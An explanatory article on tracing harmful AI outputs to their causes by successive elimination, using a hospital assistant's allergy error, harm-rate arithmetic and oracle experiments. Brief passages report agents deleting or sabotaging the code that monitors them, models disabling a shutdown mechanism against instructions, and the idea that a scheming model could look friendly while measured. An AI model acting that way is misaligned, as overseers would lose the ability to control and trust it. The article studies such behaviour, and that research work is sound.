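# Attributing harmful AI outputs to causes by successive elimination

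## Why one harmful output can have several explanations

Attributing a harmful AI output means finding which fact, instruction or aim would have changed the output if it had been different. One method is successive elimination, in which an investigator gives the model one thing it may have lacked, reruns the same case many times, measures how much of the harm remains, and then adds the next thing. The method suits large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because an investigator can run them on the same text as often as necessary.

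Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that runs on a language model. Early in a long conversation about one patient, a doctor mentions a confirmed penicillin allergy. Test results, scan reports and several unrelated questions follow. Much later, the doctor asks for an antibiotic for the patient's pneumonia, and the assistant recommends amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common drug that contains a penicillin. If the doctor follows the advice, the patient may have a severe reaction. The situation is ordinary for a hospital, since allergies to penicillin and its derivatives are the most common drug allergies and affect about 10% of patients, according to *Drug allergy*.

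The assistant's error could come from either of the language model's two sources of information, its training or its context. Training leaves general knowledge in the model's numerical parameters, such as the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. All information about the particular case comes from the context, which is the text the model processes before each reply. The context includes the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that the hospital or its software supplier places before the conversation. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum length of all this text, the surrounding software has to cut or summarize something, often the oldest part.

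The assistant may not have known the class of the drug it recommended, or it may have failed to recall it. The remedy for this missing knowledge is to train the assistant on better pharmacology or connect it to a drug database. Reminding it of the penicillin allergy would not help, because it would still not connect the drug with penicillin.

The cause may also be context loss, meaning that the model's pharmacology was sound but the allergy no longer affected its answer. The early messages may have fallen out of the context window, or they may still have been there but followed by fifty pages of laboratory values. In that case the hospital should keep the allergy list somewhere permanent, such as the system prompt, or repeat it with each prescription request, because teaching the model more pharmacology would not help.

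Or the assistant may have known both facts and recommended the drug anyway, because training had taught it to satisfy the request quickly. This could happen if its developers rewarded answers that doctors rated highly, and the doctors preferred short, direct ones. If hardly any training case involved an allergy, the quick answer was nearly always the safe one, so training did little to separate the two aims. To correct this misgeneralized goal, the developers would need to change the rewards and add training cases in which the quick answer is wrong.

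The cause of the error matters because it helps predict what else will go wrong. A pharmacy program that compares every recommendation with the allergy list would catch this error whichever of the three explanations is true, and a sensible hospital would install one. But an assistant that has learned to satisfy requests quickly will probably also fail to check the patient's kidney function and the other drugs on the chart, and an allergy check would not catch those omissions.

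Other explanations are possible besides these three. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?* traces the behaviour of language models to their data, their goals, their architecture, the system around them and the context of a conversation, and stresses that these interact. For example, the hospital's software might have attached the wrong patient's record, in which case the model is hardly at fault.

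Real models make errors very like the invented one. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions about prescribing, built from real hospital records. One model, GPT-5.4, chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4% of the cases in which a model had chosen a drug against a stated allergy. The reminder contained no pharmacology, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. The result does less to separate context loss from a misgeneralized goal, because the reminder both restores the information and signals that allergies matter to this question. That signal alone might be enough to change the behaviour of a model that was hurrying.

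### Causes as difference-makers

Calling any of these a cause implies a claim about what would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its best-known form in 1973, describing a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea back to Hume and covers the refinements made after Lewis. Two details of Lewis's account apply well to language models. First, the past is held fixed up to the moment of the change, as when an investigator keeps a conversation identical except for one edit. Second, Lewis later allowed absences to be causes, as when a gardener's failure to water the plants kills them, so a missing fact or a lost allergy can also be a cause.

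Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can lead to a dangerous recommendation on one run and a safe one on the next. Under Lewis's second definition, which covers chance events, an event is a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Repeated runs give an estimate of that likelihood. Suppose the assistant recommends a penicillin in 80 of 100 runs of the original conversation, but in only 20 of 100 when the doctor restates the allergy just before asking. The harm rate, the share of runs that produce the harmful output, has fallen by 60 percentage points. The loss of the allergy information was therefore a major cause, but the remaining 20 runs need another explanation.

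Something is a cause, then, if the harm would have been absent or less frequent had that thing been different. This definition is a little looser than Lewis's because it drops the "much", and under it the size of the difference matters as much as its existence. It also describes the case as a whole. No number of runs can establish that the one answer the doctor received would have been different.

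The definition is known to miss causes that have a backup. In the standard philosophical example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died without that shot, because the second assassin would have fired. A similar problem can arise at the hospital. If the assistant has lost the record of the allergy and also does not know that the drug is a penicillin, restoring the allergy alone does not change the output, and neither does supplying the drug's class alone. Both deficiencies look harmless when tested one at a time, and only a run with both facts supplied reveals them.

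### Mistake and misalignment

The recommendation fits all three explanations equally well, and even a precise description of the error doesn't help to choose between them. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a set of codes for auditing medical chatbots. One code is "Critical info omitted", illustrated by an ignored penicillin allergy. An auditor could apply that code correctly to every bad answer the assistant gives and still not know whether to fix the database, the system prompt or the training.

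The same ambiguity is more troubling in agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a command line or a web browser, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* opens with an agent that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the agent was confused and only trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs much stronger and more expensive measures. *Why did my model do that?* makes the same point with an agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it.

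In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) called the two possibilities "mistakes" and "misalignment", terms that much of this work now uses. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without realizing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the system causes knowing that the developer did not intend it; *If we had a misalignment warning shot* refers to the user's intent instead of the developer's. To prevent mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable models, checks on the safety of each action, gradual deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access controls like those a company would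 use against an insider it does not trust.

Missing knowledge and context loss both lead to mistakes. A misgeneralized goal is harder to classify. If the assistant noticed the allergy, recognized the drug as a penicillin, and recommended it knowing that no doctor would want this, that is misalignment. If its habit of answering quickly kept it from connecting the two facts, "mistake" seems the better word. But Shah and colleagues deliberately use "know" broadly enough to cover an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, so the habit might count as misalignment after all. They also warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything.

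Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of working in ordinary language, before they answer or act. This reasoning can suggest why a model produced a harmful output, but it does not always reflect what drove the output. If the assistant's chain of thought contained the words "the patient is allergic, but the doctor wants a quick answer", the investigator would have a strong lead but not proof. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses, which the investigator then tests by changing the model's environment.

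Such tests have overturned alarming first impressions. In one case that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes, models working on mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism despite being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. The essay lists ten such cases. Because the selection favours its argument, it cannot show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, but the cases do show that behaviour alone is poor evidence of motive.

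### Two ways of finding causes

Investigators can go further than the output in broadly two ways. They can change something in the case and run it again, or read the record of what happened and classify it.

Engineers were already using the first way in the 1990s. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, by Rayner, Carter and colleagues, describes a program that translated spoken English questions about air travel into Swedish. The program worked in stages, so a bad translation could begin with misheard words, a failed grammatical analysis or a later step. When a stage went wrong, the researchers put in the correct result where feasible and restarted the program from there. Of 1,001 utterances, the program misheard 212. Given perfect transcripts of those 212, it still failed to analyse 77 of them, or 36%, against about 10% of the utterances it had heard correctly.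 Blaming all 212 failures on the speech recognizer would therefore have greatly overstated how much a better one could help.

Researchers now call the correct result in such an experiment an oracle. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) used oracles to study computer vision programs that find objects in photographs. They sorted the errors into six types, such as a correct outline with the wrong label, and for each type they corrected every error and measured how much the program's overall score improved. Their oracles correct the program's finished answers, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Rayner and colleagues instead fed the correction back in and let the program carry on, which is much closer to what happens when an investigator restates the allergy and asks the hospital assistant again.

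Feeding in a correction can make the corrected part seem more to blame than it was. *Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution* (Kummerfeld and Klein, 2013) discusses earlier experiments on programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Other researchers had supplied part of the correct answer and measured the gain in accuracy. Because the decisions in this task depend on one another, even a partial answer gives away a great deal about the rest, which can inflate the gain. The allergy reminder has the same problem because it also acts as a hint.

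The second way comes from accident investigation. Root cause analysis began in industry, and hospitals later adopted it for serious harm to patients, according to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A team reviews records, interviews the people involved, reconstructs the sequence of events and looks for the conditions that made the error likely. Many hospitals then sort the findings into fixed categories. In one well-known case, a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name, and investigators found 17 distinct errors that contributed to the mistake. The primer cautions against calling any one of these the cause, since serious harm often occurs only when several failures coincide.

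Accident investigators have little choice but to rely on the record. *Chapter 5. Root Cause Analysis* points out that the nuclear industry cannot wait for several accidents like Three Mile Island before it analyses the causes. A hospital cannot put the same patient through the same procedure a hundred times with one detail changed. Investigators can often run that kind of test on a language model in an afternoon, if someone has kept the full transcript and, for an agent, a copy of the files it was working on. If the agent was also using live websites or other people's systems, even these may not be enough to recreate the case, and the investigator then has to rely on the record.

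## How successive elimination works, step by step

An investigation by successive elimination begins with one recorded case, such as the conversation in which the hospital assistant recommended a penicillin to an allergic patient. The investigator holds everything about the case fixed, including the system prompt, the version of the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Each run starts afresh from the same text, so no run can influence another. The procedure has five steps:

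1. Define the harmful output and choose a grader, the person or program that decides whether each answer counts as harmful.
2. Run the unchanged case many times to measure the first harm rate, h₀.
3. Add one oracle, a correct fact or instruction that the model may have lacked, and run the case the same number of times. This gives h₁, and the investigator credits the oracle with the drop from h₀ to h₁.
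4. Leave that oracle in place, so that the improved case becomes the new baseline, and add the next one. Continue until every oracle is in place.
5. Report the drop at each step, along with the residual, which is the harm rate that remains at the end.

The definition and the grader require the most judgement. For the allergy case, a short program could search each answer for the names of penicillins, but it would also flag an answer that mentions amoxicillin only to warn against it. A pharmacist would judge such answers better but would need weeks to grade 4,000 of them. Either way, the investigator should decide how to grade borderline cases before the runs begin, and hide which oracle each run received so that hopes for a particular oracle can't affect the scores. Grading errors matter most at the end, when little harm is left. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a case with a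 true harm rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of about 4%.

With k oracles, the harm rate of the unchanged case equals the sum of the drops plus the residual:

h₀ = (h₀ − h₁) + (h₁ − h₂) + … + (hₖ₋₁ − hₖ) + hₖ

Each rate after h₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything on the right cancels except h₀, and the equation holds whatever the rates are. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the investigator chose the right oracles. A useless oracle gets a share of about zero, and the harm it fails to remove goes into the other oracles' shares or the residual.

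### The allergy case in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the investigator runs the conversation 1,000 times at each step. The unchanged conversation produces a harmful recommendation in 40% of runs. The investigator then inserts a list of the common antibiotics that contain a penicillin just before the doctor's request, and the rate falls to 25%. Keeping the list and adding a sentence that restates the patient's allergy lowers the rate to 10%. Keeping both and adding an instruction that the patient's safety matters more than a quick answer lowers it to 4%.

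| Version of the conversation | Harmful runs in 1,000 | Harm rate | Drop from the previous version | Margin of error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 400 | 40% | | |
| Drug class supplied | 250 | 25% | 15 points | ±4.1 |
| Allergy restated as well | 100 | 10% | 15 points | ±3.3 |
| Priority of safety stated as well | 40 | 4% | 6 points | ±2.2 |

By this count, missing knowledge accounts for 15 of the 40 points, context loss for another 15 and a misgeneralized goal for 6, while 4 remain unexplained. The hospital could therefore prevent about three quarters of these errors by combining a drug database with a permanent allergy list. The split depends on the order of the steps, so restating the allergy before supplying the drug class might have given different shares. The 4 unexplained points are not by themselves evidence of a bad goal.

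The margins of error are there because another 1,000 runs would give slightly different counts, just as 1,000 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 500 heads. For a drop between two harm rates, each measured over n runs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( h₀(1 − h₀)/n + h₁(1 − h₁)/n )

For the drop from 40% to 25%, the two terms under the root are 0.00024 and about 0.00019. The root of their sum is about 0.021, so the margin is about 4 percentage points, and the real effect of supplying the drug class is probably between 11 and 19 points. With only 100 runs per step, the margin would be about 13 points. The safety instruction's 6-point drop would then have a margin of 7 points, and the investigator could not tell whether the instruction had any effect. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

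Errors in neighbouring shares are also linked. If the true rate with the drug class supplied were 27% and the investigator happened to measure 25%, the drug class would get 2 points too many and the restated allergy 2 points too few. The margins cover only this kind of chance error, not mistakes by the grader or the possibility that conversations about other patients would give different results.

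### Why the unchanged case comes first

If an investigator responds to a harmful answer by immediately adding the missing fact and rerunning the conversation once, a safe answer is very weak evidence that the fact mattered. In the allergy example, the answer is safe in 75% of runs with the drug class supplied, but it is also safe in 60% of runs of the unchanged conversation.

The danger is greater for rare failures. People usually investigate a case because it went wrong, and a service that handles a million conversations will produce many failures that were bad luck. If such a case has a harm rate of 1%, about 99 of 100 reruns will be safe even if what the investigator adds has no effect, so the first explanation they try will seem right. Rerunning the unchanged case first reveals the low harm rate and shows how many runs each step will need. To tell a drop from 1% to 0.5% apart from no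 change, the investigator would need well over 2,000 runs per step.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how much of the error of language models is random in this sense. They gave the same model the same question at least 30 times and used a standard formula from statistics to split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it measures the mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is the scatter of the individual answers around their average. The researchers then divided the variance by the total error and called the result "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. For a set of questions, they added up the variances and the errors separately before dividing.

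The formula simplifies when each output is either harmful or safe. If a harmful run counts as 1, a safe run counts as 0, and the target is 0, then the average error is the harm rate h, the squared bias is h², and the variance is h(1 − h). The error-incoherence for any single case is therefore 1 − h, which gives no information beyond the harm rate. In the unchanged allergy conversation, the error of 0.40 splits into 0.16 of squared bias and 0.24 of variance, so the error-incoherence is 60%.

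Over several cases, error-incoherence adds information beyond the average harm rate. One set of ten conversations might each go wrong in 40% of runs, while in another set of ten, four always go wrong and six never do. Both sets have an average harm rate of 40%, but error-incoherence is 60% for the first and zero for the second. Running each conversation only once could not tell the two sets apart.

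Hägele and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general knowledge. The researchers defined bias and variance on these tests using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias was the divergence between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance was the mean divergence between that average and the individual answers. Two other ways of splitting error into bias and variance gave similar results.

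They also ran 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark 30 times each and checked which automatic tests the repaired code passed. They asked the models about topics such as self-preservation and being switched off. Finally, they trained their own small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Their firmest finding is that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for every task and model they tried. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so they also compared longer-than-median attempts at the same question with shorter ones. The longer attempts were noticeably less consistent but about equally accurate.

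Model size had no such uniform effect. Among the Qwen3 models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest questions consistency stayed level or fell, though that trend was noisy. In the small models trained to imitate a search, bias shrank faster with size than variance did. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Agents can rarely do this because their actions often can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues took the results as evidence that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

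RobertM objected strongly to this conclusion in the essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" misleads the paper's readers. Under the paper's definition, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while almost never failing, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also found the results on model size mixed at best and thought they justified no conclusions about superintelligent systems. A member of the research team accepted part of this criticism, suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreeing that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

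Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, apologized for a hasty blog post about the study and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein argued that an AI that schemes against its developers would show up as bias, because it would steer consistently towards an outcome they do not want. RobertM replied, in the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that a schemer might look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Another commenter thought the main finding was trivial, because harder tasks bring more slips, so the random part of the error is bound to grow unless deliberate misbehaviour grows with it.

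Even for a single question, the greater scatter of answers among long attempts has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the scatter would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

The objections about superintelligence matter less to an investigator with a single incident than the fact that variance describes the pattern of failures without identifying their cause. An assistant that has lost track of an allergy and one that gives too much weight to speed may each fail in every run or in one run out of ten. In the allergy example, the oracles reduce the harm rate from 40% to 4%, and error-incoherence rises from 60% to 96% because failures have become rarer. The study's practical lesson is that long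 agent tasks need more repetitions than short questions, since their errors vary more from run to run.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a short form of successive elimination to find the causes behind this scatter. Its author would take failures from the study's data and put the relevant safety information back into the context just before the decision. If a failure persisted, the author would then give the model a way to ask for more information. Failures that survived both changes would count as flaws in the model's values. The author expects lost context to explain most of the failures, but has not run the test. As described, the test classifies each failure separately by whether the model corrects itself, so it would attribute to lost context every failure that would have disappeared on an ordinary rerun. Comparing harm rates over many runs would avoid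 this.

### Exact oracles in three small games

*LUMINA* (2026), by Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, describes a more complete experiment of this kind. The logic is the same, but it measures the rate of ordinary task failure instead of the rate of harm. To find out which skill holds language models back in tasks that take many turns, the researchers wrote three simple games in which a program can work out the right move at any moment.

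In ListWorld, the model gets a list of numbers and a shorter target list, and must remove the surplus numbers one at a time by giving their positions. Each removal moves all the later numbers up one place, so positions that were right before may now be wrong. The model must work from left to right and cannot go back, so one wrong removal ruins the task. In TreeWorld, the model searches a branching structure for an item with a given value, and must query a point to see the branches below it. In GridWorld, it crosses a square board to reach a goal within a limited number of moves, and loses three extra moves whenever it steps into a hole.

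The program could give the model three kinds of help at each turn. The planning oracle gave a small next step that needed no thinking ahead, such as the square to reach next or the advice to explore a new branch. The state-tracking oracle described the current situation, such as the model's position on the board or all the branches it had seen. History pruning deleted the earlier turns and rewrote the task as if it began from the current situation. Pruning makes sense only when the model also receives the current state, so there were six combinations instead of eight. The oracles used only information that the model could have worked out from its own context.

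Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (4B to 32B) on all three games. They tested Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on ListWorld only. They generated 3,000 tasks for ListWorld, 2,400 for TreeWorld and 1,300 for GridWorld, ranging from very short to long. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, averaged over all lengths.

| Game and model | No oracle | Planning | State | State + planning | State + pruning | All three |
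|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld, Qwen3 4B | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| ListWorld, Qwen3 8B | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 35 | 51 |
| ListWorld, Qwen3 14B | 12 | 14 | 19 | 29 | 62 | 70 |
| ListWorld, Qwen3 32B | 17 | 19 | 30 | 33 | 53 | 64 |
| TreeWorld, Qwen3 4B | 24 | 34 | 29 | 37 | 54 | 72 |
| TreeWorld, Qwen3 8B | 20 | 36 | 25 | 51 | 46 | 58 |
| TreeWorld, Qwen3 14B | 63 | 81 | 85 | 96 | 79 | 87 |
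| TreeWorld, Qwen3 32B | 49 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 66 | 82 |
| GridWorld, Qwen3 4B | 38 | 75 | 43 | 86 | 43 | 81 |
| GridWorld, Qwen3 8B | 51 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 81 | 69 |
| GridWorld, Qwen3 14B | 81 | 91 | 66 | 94 | 59 | 71 |
| GridWorld, Qwen3 32B | 73 | 96 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 81 |
| ListWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| ListWorld, Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 16 | 22 | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| ListWorld, Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 48 | 44 |
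| ListWorld, GPT-4o | 68 | 28 | 79 | 83 | 62 | 97 |

The same subtraction works for any row. Without help, the 14B model fails 88% of the ListWorld tasks. Telling it the current state lowers the failure rate by 7 points, pruning the history lowers it by another 43, and planning by another 8, which leaves 30%. The main obstacle in this game therefore seems to be the earlier turns left in the history. A planning hint on its own improves the Qwen3 models' results there by at most 3 points.

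The same oracles give very different results in the other games. Adding the pruning oracle to the state-tracking oracle raises the 32B model's failure rate from 12% to 24% in GridWorld and from 7% to 34% in TreeWorld. A cause's share can therefore be negative, though the shares still add up to the total. The state-tracking oracle alone raises the 32B model's success rate in TreeWorld by 44 points, but the 4B model's by only 5. In GridWorld, the planning oracle nearly doubles the smallest model's success rate. So an investigator who finds the main cause of failure for one model on one task has little reason to expect the same cause elsewhere.

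Part of this variation arises because models that already have high success rates have less room to improve. To adjust for that, the researchers also gave the larger models longer tasks, with lengths chosen so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. After this adjustment, planning helped models of all sizes about equally, while state tracking helped the larger models more. On average over the games, pruning helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the 14B and 32B models.

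The experiment also shows how small errors add up over a long task. Rakhsha and colleagues measured step accuracy, the share of turns on which the model made one of the best available moves. Step accuracy could be above 60% even on tasks so long that the models almost never succeeded. The reason is clear in ListWorld, where a wrong removal can't be undone. If a model got each removal right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 36% of tasks with 20 removals. At 98% per removal, it would complete 67%.

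In that case, an oracle that improves each step by 3 percentage points would raise success on the whole task by 31 points. With only two removals, the same oracle would raise it by about 6 points. The share an investigator reports for a cause thus depends partly on the length of the task, and a large share need not mean a large defect. For an agent that does harm after fifty actions, it would be worth measuring each oracle's effect on individual actions as well as on the final outcome.

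### Why exact oracles are rare

Rakhsha and colleagues could build exact oracles because they had written the games. Their program had access to the full state of the board, list or tree, and could compute a best next move from any point the model reached. Two runs of the same task soon diverge, so a note that correctly describes the situation at turn 10 of one run may be false at turn 10 of another. Some oracles therefore have to be generated during the run.

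Realistic tasks seldom allow this. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that such tasks may have many equally good solutions, and that annotating them with oracles is "often intractable or ill-defined". For example, an agent might delete a database while repairing a company's software. A state-tracking oracle would have to summarize thousands of files, and someone would have to decide which of them were relevant. If the summary included the fact that the database was in use, the agent would also get a hint that deleting it would be wrong. A planning oracle would be harder still, because engineers might disagree about the best next step. A plan that left out the deletion would also prevent the harm without explaining it.

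The allergy example lies between these extremes. A pharmacist can state exactly which drugs contain a penicillin, and the allergy is on record. But there is no single correct way to tell an assistant that safety comes before speed. One wording might reduce the harm rate by 6 points and a sterner one by 9, which would make the residual 3 points smaller.

Even a perfect oracle helps only if the model uses it. Rakhsha and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiment because they supplied every oracle as text and relied on the models to follow it. The 14B model still failed 30% of the ListWorld tasks when it had the current list, the next step and no distracting history. In some of those failures, the model may not have followed the correct information it was given. A safety investigation would need to examine those cases most closely.

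## Why the shares depend on the order of elimination

Successive elimination measures each oracle with the earlier ones already in place, so an oracle's share can change when it moves to a different position in the sequence. Bolya and colleagues raised this objection when they presented TIDE, their tool for diagnosing object detectors. They called the successive method "progressive" and instead measured every type of error from the detector's original output.

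An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph and gives the box a label, such as "dog", and a confidence score. The table lists TIDE's six types of error and the oracle for each.

| Error type | What the detector did | What the oracle does |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Placed the box well but gave it the wrong label | Corrects the label |
| Localization | Gave the right label but placed the box badly | Moves the box |
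| Both | Gave the wrong label and placed the box badly | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | Drew a second box around an object it had already found | Deletes the extra box |
| Background | Drew a box where there is no object | Deletes the box |
| Missed object | Failed to find an object, with no mislabelled or misplaced box to account for it | Stops counting the object |

A box is well placed if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. If the overlap is a tenth of that area or less, the error counts as background.

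TIDE measures how much each correction raises the detector's average precision. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. When the detector includes boxes it is less confident about, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale where 100 is perfect. If AP is the original score, AP(a) the score after oracle a, and AP(a, b) the score after both a and b, then there are two ways to score oracle a:

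individual change = AP(a) − AP

progressive change after b = AP(a, b) − AP(b)

The standard evaluation tool for COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, corrected error types progressively, with background errors second to last. Bolya and colleagues applied this method to the output of a detector called Mask R-CNN, then swapped the background and classification corrections. The detector's errors were the same, but the apparent contribution of background errors shrank greatly and that of the other types grew. Bolya and colleagues therefore doubted another study's conclusion, reached with the progressive method, that background errors mattered far more than any other type. They also found that faulty labels accounted for 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors.

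### Which objections apply to harm rates

Bolya and colleagues argued that progressive scoring is strongly biased towards the errors an investigator fixes last, mainly because of how precision is calculated. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes, of which 60 are correct, 20 are background errors and 20 are duplicates. Deleting the background errors first raises precision from 60% to 75%, because 60 of the remaining 80 boxes are correct. Deleting them after the duplicates raises it from 75% to 100%. The same 20 deletions therefore add 15 points if made first and 25 if made last. Corrections that raise recall add to the bias because they widen the precision-recall curve, so later gains in precision increase the score more.

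Neither effect arises with a harm rate, because its denominator is the number of runs, which no oracle changes. In a set of 1,000 runs, making 20 harmful runs safe lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, whether 400 runs were harmful before or 40. We therefore have no general reason to expect the last oracle to get too much credit. The order can still matter, because the number of runs that an oracle makes safe may depend on which other oracles are in place, but this can favour the first oracle as easily as the last.

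They also object that developers improve a detector a little at a time and never correct every misplaced box before starting on the labels, so a progressive score describes a situation that will not occur. This objection is weaker for the hospital assistant, because a hospital can put every patient's allergies into the system prompt and then ask what a drug database would add. It is stronger for a misgeneralized goal, which retraining may reduce but not remove.

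Individual scoring also has a drawback, as Bolya and colleagues acknowledge, because the separate gains don't necessarily sum to the combined gain. Mask R-CNN scored 58.1. Deleting all its false detections added 15.9 points, and separately, no longer counting the objects it had failed to detect added 17.8. Adding both gains to the original score gives 91.8, but applying both corrections gave 100, so 8.2 points can't be attributed to either correction alone. The same kind of gap can appear with harm rates.

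### The allergy case in all four combinations

The earlier figures for the allergy case came from a single order, in which the investigator supplied the drug class and then restated the allergy. To find out whether the order matters, the investigator needs one more version of the conversation, with the allergy restated but no information about the drug class. Suppose this version produces a harmful recommendation in 340 of 1,000 runs. Leaving the safety instruction aside, the four combinations have these harm rates:

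| | Allergy not restated | Allergy restated |
|---|---|---|
| Drug class not supplied | 40% | 34% |
| Drug class supplied | 25% | 10% |

The same four numbers give several different sets of shares, in percentage points:

| Method | Missing knowledge | Context loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination, drug class first | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Successive elimination, allergy first | 24 | 6 | 30 |
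| Individual elimination | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Average of the two orders | 19.5 | 10.5 | 30 |

The two causes look equally important in one order, but missing knowledge looks four times as important as context loss in the other. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the effect of a fix under different starting conditions. Restating the allergy prevents 6 harmful answers in 100 at a hospital that has changed nothing else, and 15 in 100 at a hospital that has already connected the assistant to a drug database.

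Individual elimination leaves 9 of the 30 points unattributed, because they disappear only when both facts are present. To check whether this gap is due to chance, the investigator can calculate a margin of error from all four harm rates in the same way as for a single drop. With 1,000 runs per combination, the margin is about 5 points, so the gap is probably real. With 100 runs, it would be about 17 points, too large to tell whether the two causes interacted.

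The gap makes sense because the assistant needs both facts to avoid the error. In the simplest reading of the table, it lacks only the drug class in 15 runs out of 100, only the allergy in 6, and both in 9, while the other 10 harmful runs have some other cause. A fix that works does not prove that what it repaired was the only thing wrong. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) makes this point about the stages a language model uses to turn text into an answer. Because the stages interact, a lower error rate after one stage is changed shows that the system is sensitive to that change, but not that the stage is the only root cause.

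### Causes that need each other and causes that can act alone

Causes can combine in two opposite ways. Sometimes harm occurs only when two things are wrong at once, so correcting either prevents it. For example, an assistant might overlook an allergy only when the allergy was mentioned far back in the conversation and the assistant is also hurrying. Either restating the allergy or telling the assistant to take more care would then prevent the mistake.

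In other cases, each problem is sufficient to cause the harm without the other, as when the assistant lacks both the allergy and the drug's class, so correcting only one achieves nothing. If the unchanged case has a harm rate of 40% and each pattern occurs in its pure form, the results are as follows:

| | The causes need each other | Each cause is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate with either fix alone | 0% | 40% |
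| Harm rate with both fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Individual share of each cause | 40 points | 0 points |
| Share of the cause that comes first | 40 points | 0 points |
| Share of the cause that comes second | 0 points | 40 points |
| Average share of each cause | 20 points | 20 points |

Epidemiologists have long worked with both patterns. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a "sufficient cause" as a complete set of conditions that makes a disease inevitable, and a "component cause" as each condition in that set. They compare this to a light, which comes on only if the switch is in the right position, the wiring is sound, the bulb works and there is power. People tend to call the switch the cause because it usually changes last.

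Their numerical example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer. The rate per 100,000 people per year is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. If those who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases need both causes and count towards both percentages.

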